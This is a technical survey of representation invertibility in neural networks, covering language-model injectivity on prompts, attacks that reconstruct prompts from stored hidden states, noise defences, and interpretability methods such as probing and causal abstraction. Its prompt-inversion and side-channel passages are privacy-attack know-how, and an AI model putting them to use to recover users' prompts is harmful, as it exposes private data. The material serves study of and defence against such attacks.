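- When a classifier could decline to answer the ImageNet images it was least sure about, an ordinary network was highly competitive with the specialised methods.
- For detecting images very different from ImageNet, deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the ordinary network.
- When CIFAR-10 classifiers chose which images people should label next, DUQ came close to ensembles of ten networks while using only one. On two data sets of tables, most methods did no better than choosing at random.

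An ensemble took about 25 hours to train on ImageNet, while a single network took three, so single-network methods remain attractive even where ensembles are more accurate.

### Signal and nuisance

Robustness requires a classifier to ignore differences that don't matter, which a network can do by shrinking them. A lower bound μ limits how much it can shrink any difference. Suppose each input has two coordinates, a signal s that is 1 or −1 and determines the class, and a nuisance n between −10 and 10 that is unrelated to the class. Two inputs of the same class can be 20 apart, while two inputs of different classes can be only 2 apart.

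Some classifiers work best if all inputs of the same class have features closer together than any two inputs of different classes. A feature map leaves the first pair at least 20μ apart and the second at most 2ν apart. So the condition requires 20μ < 2ν, or a distortion above 10. A map that preserves all distances can't meet it. The features

f(s, n) = (s, 0.05n)

do, with μ = 0.05, ν = 1 and a distortion of 20. Inputs of the same class now have features at most 1 apart, and inputs of different classes at least 2.

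The features are still injective, so n can be recovered from them, although recovery multiplies an error in the second feature by 20. A readout can then discard the nuisance completely, for example by giving the two classes the scores s/√2 and −s/√2. The map from input to scores has ν = 1. At s = 1 the margin is √2, so the certified radius is 1, which equals the distance to the boundary at s = 0. The predicted class depends only on the sign of s, so changing n alone cannot affect it.

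A detector that reads both features can still flag an input with an unusual nuisance value, even though the classifier gives the same answer as before. For example, when n = 100, the second feature is 5, but it never exceeds 0.5 in the training data.

This readout works because someone knew which coordinate was the signal. If n had the same sign as s in every training example, like the pixel that revealed the digit, a readout based on n would fit the training data just as well. It would ignore the signal, even though the features and their μ would be the same.

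## Language models are injective on prompts, but with what margin

A language model reads a prompt as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues guarantees that different prompts get different hidden states with probability one. But it doesn't establish how far apart these states are, which determines whether noise or rounding can make two prompts indistinguishable.

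### Lossy layers, distinct prompts

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It therefore gives (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (2, 4, 6) the same output, ignoring the small constant ε that prevents division by zero. If the input can be any real vector, every input shares its output with infinitely many others.

But each token enters the model as one particular vector from an embedding table. Two tokens collide at a normalisation layer only if their vectors belong to the same family. If the 128,000 vectors in the table are random, with 4,096 coordinates each, this has probability zero.

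The map a + √2·b, which has no collisions on whole numbers, shows the same effect. If any number θ may replace √2, and a and b range from 0 to 99, then (a, b) and (a', b') collide only if b ≠ b' and

θ = (a − a')/(b' − b).

There are only finitely many such fractions, so a θ drawn at random between 0 and 1 avoids all of them with probability one. The proof for transformers has the same structure, with θ standing for all the model's weights.

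### The proof

The first step is to show that the last token's final hidden state r(s; θ) for a prompt s is a real-analytic function of the weights θ, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Matrix products are polynomials, attention uses exponentials, layer normalisation divides by a number that ε keeps positive, and GELU, a common activation function, is real-analytic, so the model built from them is too.

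For two different prompts s and t, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(t; θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve in the plane. ReLU doesn't have this property because it is zero for all negative numbers but not for positive ones. Von Strauss therefore treats ReLU models as slightly outside the formal result.

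It remains to find one setting of the weights at which h is not zero. There are two cases:

- If the prompts have different lengths or different last tokens, set the weights inside all the transformer blocks to zero. Each block then passes its input on unchanged, and the final state is just the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Choosing different vectors separates the prompts.
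- If the prompts have the same length and last token, find the first position where they differ. Make one attention head in the first block attend almost entirely from the last position to this one, and choose the embeddings so that it copies a nonzero value for s and zero for t. The later blocks pass the difference on.

So any two prompts collide only for a set of weights with measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of these sets also has measure zero, and random initial weights fall outside it with probability one.

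Training could in principle move the weights onto a collision. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss. The Jacobian determinant of this step is also real-analytic in θ, so one point where it isn't zero is enough to show that it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. When all weights are zero, the determinant is

(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ,

where d is the length of a hidden state and w is the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the probabilities in the training target. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for every η between 0 and 1. Away from its zeros, a step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region into a set without volume. If the weights had a probability density before the step, they still have one afterwards, so they avoid all collisions with probability one after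 any finite number of steps.

The argument works for any choice of training batches. An earlier theorem by Sutter and colleagues covered only random initial weights, and only the hidden states at all positions taken together. Von Strauss extends the result for last-token states to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. This extension does not cover clipping, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates.

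One can still construct collisions by hand. For example, if two tokens have the same embedding, swapping one for the other never changes the hidden state.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to next-token probabilities. The proof needs only one more separating example, in which the first two rows of the output matrix are a and b, the normalised final states for the two prompts, and all other rows are zero. The first token is then the most likely after the first prompt, and the second token is the most likely after the second. The full list of probabilities therefore determines the prompt, although the text a model writes does not, since many prompts lead to the same answer.

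They use this to study data that a model generated under a hidden system prompt. In theory, with unlimited data, no other system prompt predicts the data as well as the hidden one. In their experiments, a model instructed to love a certain animal generated only sequences of numbers, and their search recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search recovered the prompt's meaning but not its exact words, because finding the prompt that best predicts the data is a hard search problem.

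### Why probability one gives no margin

The theorem would still hold if training made the hidden states of two prompts almost identical. Suppose a model with a single weight θ gives two prompts the hidden states 0 and θ, and the training loss is θ²/2. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, 200 steps shrink the distance between the hidden states by a factor of more than a billion, but never to zero.

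A small margin may also be unavoidable. For whole numbers a and b from 0 to 99, the map (a, b) ↦ a + θb is injective for almost every θ between 0 and 1, but its margin is never above 0.01. By a theorem of Dirichlet, for each such θ there is a whole number q from 1 to 99 for which qθ is within 0.01 of a whole number p, so the inputs (p, 0) and (0, q) have outputs at most 0.01 apart.

The same kind of crowding affects language models with long prompts. Suppose N prompts have hidden states of d numbers, all of length at most R, with separation margin m. Balls of radius m/2 around these states don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2. Comparing volumes gives

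N(m/2)ᵈ ≤ (R + m/2)ᵈ, and therefore m ≤ 2R/(N^(1/d) − 1).

Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For prompts of 4,096 tokens, N^(1/d) is therefore about 128,000, and the margin is at most R/64,000. The model also accepts prompts ten times as long, for which the margin is below 10⁻⁵⁰ R.

In finite precision, such crowding forces some prompts to share exactly the same state. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. Each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes exact real numbers. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so the prompts people actually write may be much further apart.

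### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and computer code, and compared the last-token states of all of them, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance was below 10⁻⁶, and found none in any model or layer. This table gives the smallest distances for four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
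|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Von Strauss found that hidden states also get longer with depth, and that the margins stay roughly stable when divided by the average length. The increase in margins with depth therefore doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better.

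In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma-3-1B. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. Comparing the continuations of each prompt with one another gives about that many pairs for Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but only about 13 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

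These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since Llama's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. They also miss some of the most likely near-collisions. Two texts picked at random usually differ almost everywhere, and the second test changes only the last token. A long document with one comma changed near the beginning may be much harder to distinguish from the original. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reports a similar search on DNA sequences and notes that such a test neither establishes injectivity nor determines whether inversion is practical.

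### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions in one layer. In the language models they study, the state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. SipIt can therefore recover the prompt from left to right. At each position, it tries tokens, each appended to the tokens already recovered, until one reproduces the observed state.

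Recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2 Small one token at a time takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. Trying all prompts of that length would take about 10⁹⁴ trials. SipIt also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, ten of them random token sequences, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier method that searches for a whole prompt using gradients, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none.

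SipIt can recover a prompt even though long prompts crowd together, because it only has to distinguish the possible next tokens after a known beginning. Even 128,000 candidate tokens can have states that are far apart in 4,096 dimensions. By the half-margin argument, recovery tolerates an error at each position of up to half the smallest distance between these states.

In another test, SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. On average it tried about 60 tokens per position for Mistral and 270 for Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness to noise. But if the search uses the same 4-bit weights as the model that produced the states, the right token reproduces its state exactly, so the test involves no noise.

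Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small. The code recovered every prompt, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

Their own method starts at each position with an arbitrary embedding vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's output is close to the observed state. It then tests the real tokens nearest to this vector. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts completely. With up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, it recovered 97.5%.

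The search fails mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common words lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong word. Names, digits and technical terms are easier to recover, and they suspect that random passwords are too. The search causes these failures, not collisions, since SipIt recovers the same kind of prompt without error.

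An attacker can also tell whether the recovery has worked. After choosing each token, the method runs it through the model and measures how far the resulting state is from the observed one. This error stays near 10⁻¹¹ for a correct prompt but jumps after a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated errors of correct and incorrect recoveries differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

### How far an edit moves the hidden state

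Von Strauss defines the distance between two prompts of equal length as the number of tokens that differ, so μ here is the smallest distance that hidden states move per changed token. He measured μ on prompts from film reviews and web pages, in Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

For each layer he sampled 50,000 pairs of prompts, divided the distance between their hidden states by the number of tokens that differ between the prompts, and took the 1st percentile of these ratios. Using the 1st percentile reduces the influence of outliers, but it doesn't give a lower bound on μ, which is at most the smallest ratio in the sample. The sample also almost certainly contains no pair that differs in a single token.

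The estimates fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss concludes that a fixed number of edits moves the hidden state less in a long prompt, which is plausible, but his measurement can't establish it. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position, so the distance between their hidden states is divided by about 500, compared with about 16 for short texts. His normalised margins hardly changed with length. If typical distances don't change either, the ratio must fall by a factor of about 32 even if single edits have the same effect. Changing one token at a time in short and long prompts would show whether single edits have less effect in long ones.

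Other comparisons are less affected because they use prompts of the same length. After normalisation, Llama models generally had larger margins and larger estimates of μ than Qwen models at similar depths. Neither quantity drifted while von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, so the gradual collapse in the one-weight example, though possible, did not happen there.

### Rounding weights and rounding hidden states

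Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models and found no collisions. Here are the smallest distances in the last layer:

| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

With 4-bit weights, the minimum distance grows 1.8 times for Llama and 1.5 times for Mistral, although the paper states that quantisation more than doubles it. The Llama baseline of 1.274 is uncertain. An earlier table gives 0.620 for the same model and layer and lists 1.274 for Mistral, so the baseline may be a copying error. If 0.620 is correct, the distance for Llama more than doubles. Either way, a larger distance means better separation only if the hidden states haven't grown by the same factor.

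von Strauss left the weights alone and rounded the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding each coordinate to 8 bits caused no collisions among the sampled prompts, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

These results are compatible. Quantising the weights produces a slightly different network, whose hidden states can still take many values per coordinate. Rounding the states to 4 bits leaves at most 16 values per coordinate. Von Strauss spaced these values evenly across a range set by the largest coordinate in the layer, so one very large coordinate can make the steps too coarse for all the others. He notes that using a separate range for each coordinate could reduce the damage.

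The theorem doesn't cover either kind of quantisation. 4-bit weights can take only finitely many values, and a finite set of weights has measure zero, so a result about almost all weights need not hold for them. The evidence that such models keep prompts apart is only empirical. The largest model Nikolaou and colleagues tested was a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, in which the smallest last-layer distance was 3.975.

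### Recovery from a single hidden state

SipIt needs the hidden states at every position, although the theorem guarantees that the last state alone determines the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. So far, researchers who have only the last state have trained a second model to guess the text.

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) writes that language models aren't strictly invertible, because their components aren't bijective, but that nearly all of them are invertible on a finite data set, because different inputs get different outputs. He therefore proposes a practical definition, under which a model is invertible only if someone can find an accurate inverse with a reasonable amount of computation, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

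By this standard, ordinary language models fail. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct web text from the last token's final hidden state, and measured the share of tokens they got right:

| Length of text | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| 64 tokens | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 256 tokens | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 512 tokens | 5.3% | 5.6% |

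At 512 tokens this is hardly better than the 4.7% that Badger measured for small models with random weights. But a single vector can hold much more recoverable text, since decoders recovered over 95% of the tokens in 256-token texts when he trained encoders specifically to preserve their input. Training a model to predict the next token apparently doesn't make it store the earlier ones in a form that is easy to read out.

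Badger's decoders could extract little information about the input from language models' hidden states. He concludes that the states contain little, but a better decoder might extract more. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages from single states, using whichever layer worked best. They trained a small adapter that turns the state into input for an existing language model, which writes out the text. Word overlap with the original ranged from 46% for Llama-3.2-3B to 64% for Gemma-7B. Using a larger model to write the text didn't help, and as passages got longer, the reconstructions lost exact words faster than they lost the topic.

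### Stored hidden states are private data

Companies may store a model's hidden states to avoid recomputing them, or send them between machines when a phone runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that these hidden states deserve the same legal protection as the prompts themselves. In 2024, the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data and doesn't address the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt.

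The experiments support their view if the attacker has both the states at every position and the model's weights. An attacker with only a single state learns less, but can still learn what a prompt is about. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on a small Llama model running on a local device. The attackers estimate a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, and a second model, trained on 2.68 million prompts and their states, uses it to reconstruct the prompt's meaning.

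An attacker with a single state can also test guesses by running each suspected prompt through the model and comparing the resulting state with the one they have. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested whether adding Gaussian noise to a state from a middle layer can prevent this. None of 1,536 noise settings gave both moderate privacy and moderately useful predictions. The paper describes SipIt as working from a single state, but SipIt needs the states at all positions.

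One approach is to concentrate the noise in directions where it hides the prompt but affects the predictions as little as possible. In Mistral-7B, this reduced the success rate of an attacker who picks the nearest candidate from above 90% to 7%, but it also made the predictions much worse. An attacker who knew how the noise was distributed, and gave less weight to the noisy directions, still succeeded every time.

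Bell also proves a limit for all Gaussian noise that affects every direction. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, and let F be the matrix for which a small change v in the hidden state changes the next-token prediction by about ½vᵀFv. (The unit is the nat, a measure of the difference between probability distributions.) Keeping the average damage below B requires ½tr(FΣ) ≤ B. In coordinates where F is the identity, the noise variances in the d directions add up to at most 2B, so at least one direction has a variance of at most 2B/d. A difference of length 1 in that direction is at least

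√(d/(2B))

standard deviations of the noise. For d = 4,096 and B = 1, this is about 45, so the noise can't hide the difference. But no two real prompts need to differ in this direction, and Bell notes that the proof alone doesn't explain the failure of all 1,536 settings.

Adding noise to the hidden state can protect prompts if usefulness doesn't matter. One method, which adds more noise to the coordinates that affect predictions less, kept the best attacker's success rate at or below 0.1% in all 32 combinations of model and layer. In GPT-2, a trained inverter recovered 94% of text beginnings exactly without noise, and none with this noise. Bell achieved a better compromise between privacy and usefulness by training a new kind of transformer whose predictions depend on only a small part of the hidden state, so noise in the rest does less harm. However, this transformer predicted text less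 accurately than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text.

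## What a lossless representation does and does not explain

If different prompts always get different hidden states, a hidden state determines everything about its prompt, from the language to the number of commas. Nikolaou and colleagues expect this to help interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their answers. Researchers in this field often use a probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a hidden state. If a probe for the tense of a sentence fails, injectivity rules out the explanation that the network has discarded the tense. The probe may instead be too simple or have had too little training data.

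Injectivity also makes successful probes less informative. Since the state determines every property of the prompt, a powerful enough probe with enough data can predict any of them, whether or not the network uses it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recount the proposed remedies, such as checking how much a probe can memorise or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, and say the debate was never resolved.

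In bijective image networks, an inverse can also reveal which input an altered hidden state corresponds to, because every hidden state corresponds to exactly one image, although that image may not look natural. This rarely works for language models, because their prompts produce only a finite set of states. An altered state almost never corresponds to any prompt, so SipIt would find no token that reproduces it.

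### Present but hard to decode

Encryption shows how information can be present but hard to read. Suppose the message is a single bit m, the key is a random bit k, and the ciphertext c is 1 if m and k differ and 0 if they agree. A state that contains only c has no information about m, because both messages are equally likely for either value of c. A state that contains both k and c determines m. But a linear probe, which adds up weighted coordinates and turns the sum into a probability, can do no better than guessing. The four possible pairs of k and c form the corners of a square, with m equal to 0 at two opposite corners and 1 at the other two, so no straight line separates the two messages.

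Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed a measure of usable information in 2020 that captures this difference. One first chooses a family V of permitted decoders. The usable information about Y in a state X is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(Y) that a decoder in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average it can achieve with X. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. In the example, the state (k, c) contains one bit of mutual information about m, but no usable information for linear probes. A small nonlinear probe can extract the whole bit.

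Replacing (k, c) with (k, m) makes the message m linearly readable. This step only swaps two corners of the square, so it adds no information, and on these four points it has μ = 1/√2, ν = √2 and a distortion of 2. Good Lipschitz constants therefore don't guarantee that a simple probe will work. Later layers can also increase usable information, although none can increase mutual information with the input.

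If RSA replaced the one-bit cipher, even large nonlinear probes should fail without the private key. Language models don't encrypt their inputs, but Badger's decoders still recovered little of a long text from a single state, even though that state determines the whole text according to the theorem.

A network may not use information even if a decoder can recover it perfectly. For example, a network that receives (k, m) and outputs k ignores the message m, even though a linear probe can recover it. Testing for use requires changing the information and checking whether the output changes.

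### Translating hidden states into named factors

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) use an invertible network for such tests in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. They leave the original network unchanged and train a second network T, made of affine coupling layers and similar blocks, to translate a hidden state z into several groups of numbers, called factors. Each factor should represent one concept, such as the digit or the colour in an image of a coloured digit, except for a residual factor that holds everything else. To change one concept, they replace its factor, apply T⁻¹, and pass the resulting state to the rest of the original network.

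Because T⁻¹(T(z)) = z, translating a state with T and back leaves it unchanged, so the original network loses no accuracy. Esser and colleagues contrast this with methods that redesign the network to make it interpretable, which they say always trade off some performance.

T learns a concept from pairs of images that share it, such as two pictures of the same species. Training treats every factor as Gaussian with variance 1. For a pair of images a and b that share concept F, it expects

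factor F of b = σ · (factor F of a) + noise with variance 1 − σ²,

with σ between 0 and 1, and no correlation between the images in the other factors. With σ = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the two images must have similar values in factor F. A user can also define a concept with two sketches, for example one with round curves and one with angular ones. A style-transfer program then produces training images in both styles.

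The number of dimensions for each factor is estimated from how strongly the hidden states of such pairs correlate. For coloured digits and 64-dimensional hidden states, the estimates were 12 dimensions for the digit and 19 for the colour in an autoencoder, and 22 and 11 in a digit classifier. Less of the classifier's state apparently represents colour, although the estimate assumes that the coordinates are jointly Gaussian.

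Esser and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Changing the colour factor hardly affected the classifier's answers, while changing the digit factor often did. A ResNet-50 trained on animal faces was insensitive to a factor for greyness but not to one for roundness. A probe can show that colour is decodable from the digit classifier's states, but these tests also show that colour has little effect on its answers.

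The factors' names are less certain than the inverse. When Esser and colleagues changed faces along a direction for beards, the apparent gender also changed in three of four examples, because beards and gender are correlated in the photographs. The affine coupling layers in T also have no positive μ on the whole space, so a small change to a factor could cause a large change in the hidden state. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) addresses a related problem by using invertible networks to recover what an existing network's representation ignores, again without retraining that network.

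An invertible generative classifier builds the inverse into the classifier itself. It is a normalizing flow f that maps the images of each class y to a Gaussian around a centre m_y. If all classes are equally common, the odds of class a against class b are

exp(½‖f(x) − m_b‖² − ½‖f(x) − m_a‖²).

The Jacobian determinant is the same for both classes, so it cancels from the odds. In one dimension with class centres at 2 and −2, an image with f(x) = 0.5 has odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of the first class. The decision changes at f(x) = 0, and f⁻¹ can produce the images between 0.5 and 0, so a user can see what would have changed the answer.

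In 2020, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues trained such a classifier on ImageNet. They reported that its decisions were much easier to explain than an ordinary network's and that it was more robust in some respects. But it was less accurate, because it also had to model image details unrelated to the class. Behrmann and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they gave the flow objective more weight in their CIFAR-10 classifier.

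Multiplying out the squares shows that the odds depend on f(x) only through its component along m_a − m_b. With 1,000 classes, at most 999 directions affect the answer, so this classifier has the same kind of invariance as Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network. The inverse of f can display the ignored directions, but it doesn't make the classifier use them.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

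Many interpretability researchers want to know which algorithm a network follows, not only which concepts affect its answers. Causal abstraction defines a network as implementing an algorithm if changes to the network's internal values affect the answer in the same way as the corresponding changes to the algorithm's variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small circuit, of which the following is a simplified version. The input is four bits. The algorithm computes B₁, whether the first two bits are equal, and B₂, whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree. The network computes

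h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃),
y = |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|,

and answers "yes" if y = 0.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has for another input, the source. For the base (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs are equal and the answer is "yes". For the source (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair is unequal, and copying B₁ from the source to the base changes the answer to "no". The corresponding intervention on the network copies h₁ and h₂. This changes the base's hidden state from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), so y becomes 1 and the network's answer also changes to "no". The network and the algorithm agree for every choice of base and source, so h₁ and h₂ together play the role of B₁. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

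Copying h₁ alone doesn't work. With the base (0, 1, 0, 1) and the same source, it turns the hidden state (0, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0, 1), and the network answers "no" where the algorithm still answers "yes". But a single number is enough if one first rotates the coordinates to

u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

This rotation is an alignment map, an invertible function that translates the hidden state into the variables of the algorithm. Copying u always has the right effect, but it can create states that no input produces. For example, if (h₁, h₂) is (0, 0) for the base and (1, 0) for the source, copying u from the source to the base gives (0.5, 0.5). The network still answers correctly here, but the definition doesn't rule out such abnormal states.

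In larger networks, researchers use gradient descent to find an alignment map that makes as many interventions as possible have the predicted effect. They usually allow only rotations because they assume networks represent concepts as directions. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite contrary findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, which is a reason to allow nonlinear alignment maps too.

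### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without restrictions on the alignment map, causal abstraction can no longer distinguish between algorithms. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
2. The network is injective on its inputs at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that produces it without a tie.
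4. The network is large enough to assign a separate neuron to each of the algorithm's variables, in the order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map for which each interchange intervention on the network gives the same output as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The interventions may use only values that an input or an earlier intervention of the same kind can produce.

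To illustrate the proof, suppose there are four prompts and an alignment map sends their hidden states to the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so that either coordinate alone identifies the prompt. Copying the first coordinate from prompt 3 (the source) to prompt 1 (the base) gives (3, 1). No prompt produces this pair, so the inverse of the alignment map may send it to any unused hidden state. The proof uses one for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for this base and source. Repeating this for the other 11 mixed pairs makes the alignment map a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, which the network only has to output.

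The construction depends on injectivity because no function could give two prompts different coordinates if they had the same hidden state. The third assumption guarantees that some hidden state produces each answer. Since networks are continuous, a region around that state gives the same answer, so the proof can always find an unused state. The fifth assumption covers interventions in which the base and source are the same prompt. These interventions change nothing, so the network must already answer correctly.

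The theorem covers only algorithms that compute the same answers as the network, so it is narrower than its slogan that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. It is still a problem, because causal abstraction should distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. Philosophers met a similar difficulty when defining what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that early definitions required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's, and that "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too permissive.

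The injectivity theorem establishes the second assumption for language models, at least with exact real numbers, so a result that looks helpful for interpretability is also a premise of this objection. The third assumption may fail in models with large vocabularies, where some tokens might never be the most likely, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### High scores on untrained networks

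The theorem proves that an alignment map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear alignment maps with the RevNet architecture. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons was trained to classify whether the equality of the first two of four input vectors matched the equality of the last two, as in the circuit above. The trained networks were more than 99% accurate. When the alignment maps were rotations, the intervention accuracy for the natural algorithm, which computes both equalities, dropped sharply in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, intervention accuracy exceeded 80% even for networks with random weights.

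The language-model experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named. Of the four Pythia models tested, which had 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes, and less accurately with the two trained models that had not learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely.

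These models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments go beyond what the theorem proves. They show that the alignment map can supply an ability that the network lacks.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment where the right answer was known. They trained small networks to compute the logical formula (P and Q) or (Q and R) using one of two equivalent algorithms. The first computes both conjunctions, and the second computes Q and "P or R". For networks trained to use the first, linear maps gave nearly perfect intervention accuracy for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. For networks trained to use the second, accuracy for the first algorithm was about 65%. With nonlinear maps the differences almost vanished, so the method could no longer identify which algorithm the researchers had trained a network to use.

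Testing generalisation can expose some of these false matches. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment with the random 410-million-parameter model. With the trained model, nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps fairly well. The alignment with the random model had apparently depended on familiar names. This test separates a trained network from a random one, but the experiment with the logical formula shows that two algorithms can remain indistinguishable despite good scores on unseen inputs.

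Sutter, Minder and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can make the network appear to implement an algorithm that it doesn't. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

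### Information that the network ignores

Linear maps can be misleading too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding to a language model a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. This information is trivially easy to decode, but the model can't use it because the neuron has no outgoing connections.

An alignment map can nevertheless make it look as if this neuron determined whether the next verb is singular or plural. Let g be the neuron's value and n the state's position along a direction that controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0. "The man" has g = −3 and "the woman" has g = 3. Both are singular, with n = −2. Now rotate the two coordinates by 45 degrees:

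u = (g + n)/√2, v = (n − g)/√2.

Copying u from "the woman" to "the man" gives a state with g = 0 and n = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The rotation and its inverse have turned the difference in g into a change in n. The intervention changes the verb only because the alignment map connects two directions that the network keeps separate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a connection a parasite feature.

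A rotation of this kind can move n by at most half the difference in g, so it would fail here if the two values of g were as close as −1 and 1. A linear map that also stretches would still succeed, since copying g while keeping n − 2g fixed moves n from −2 to 2. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can create parasite features whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

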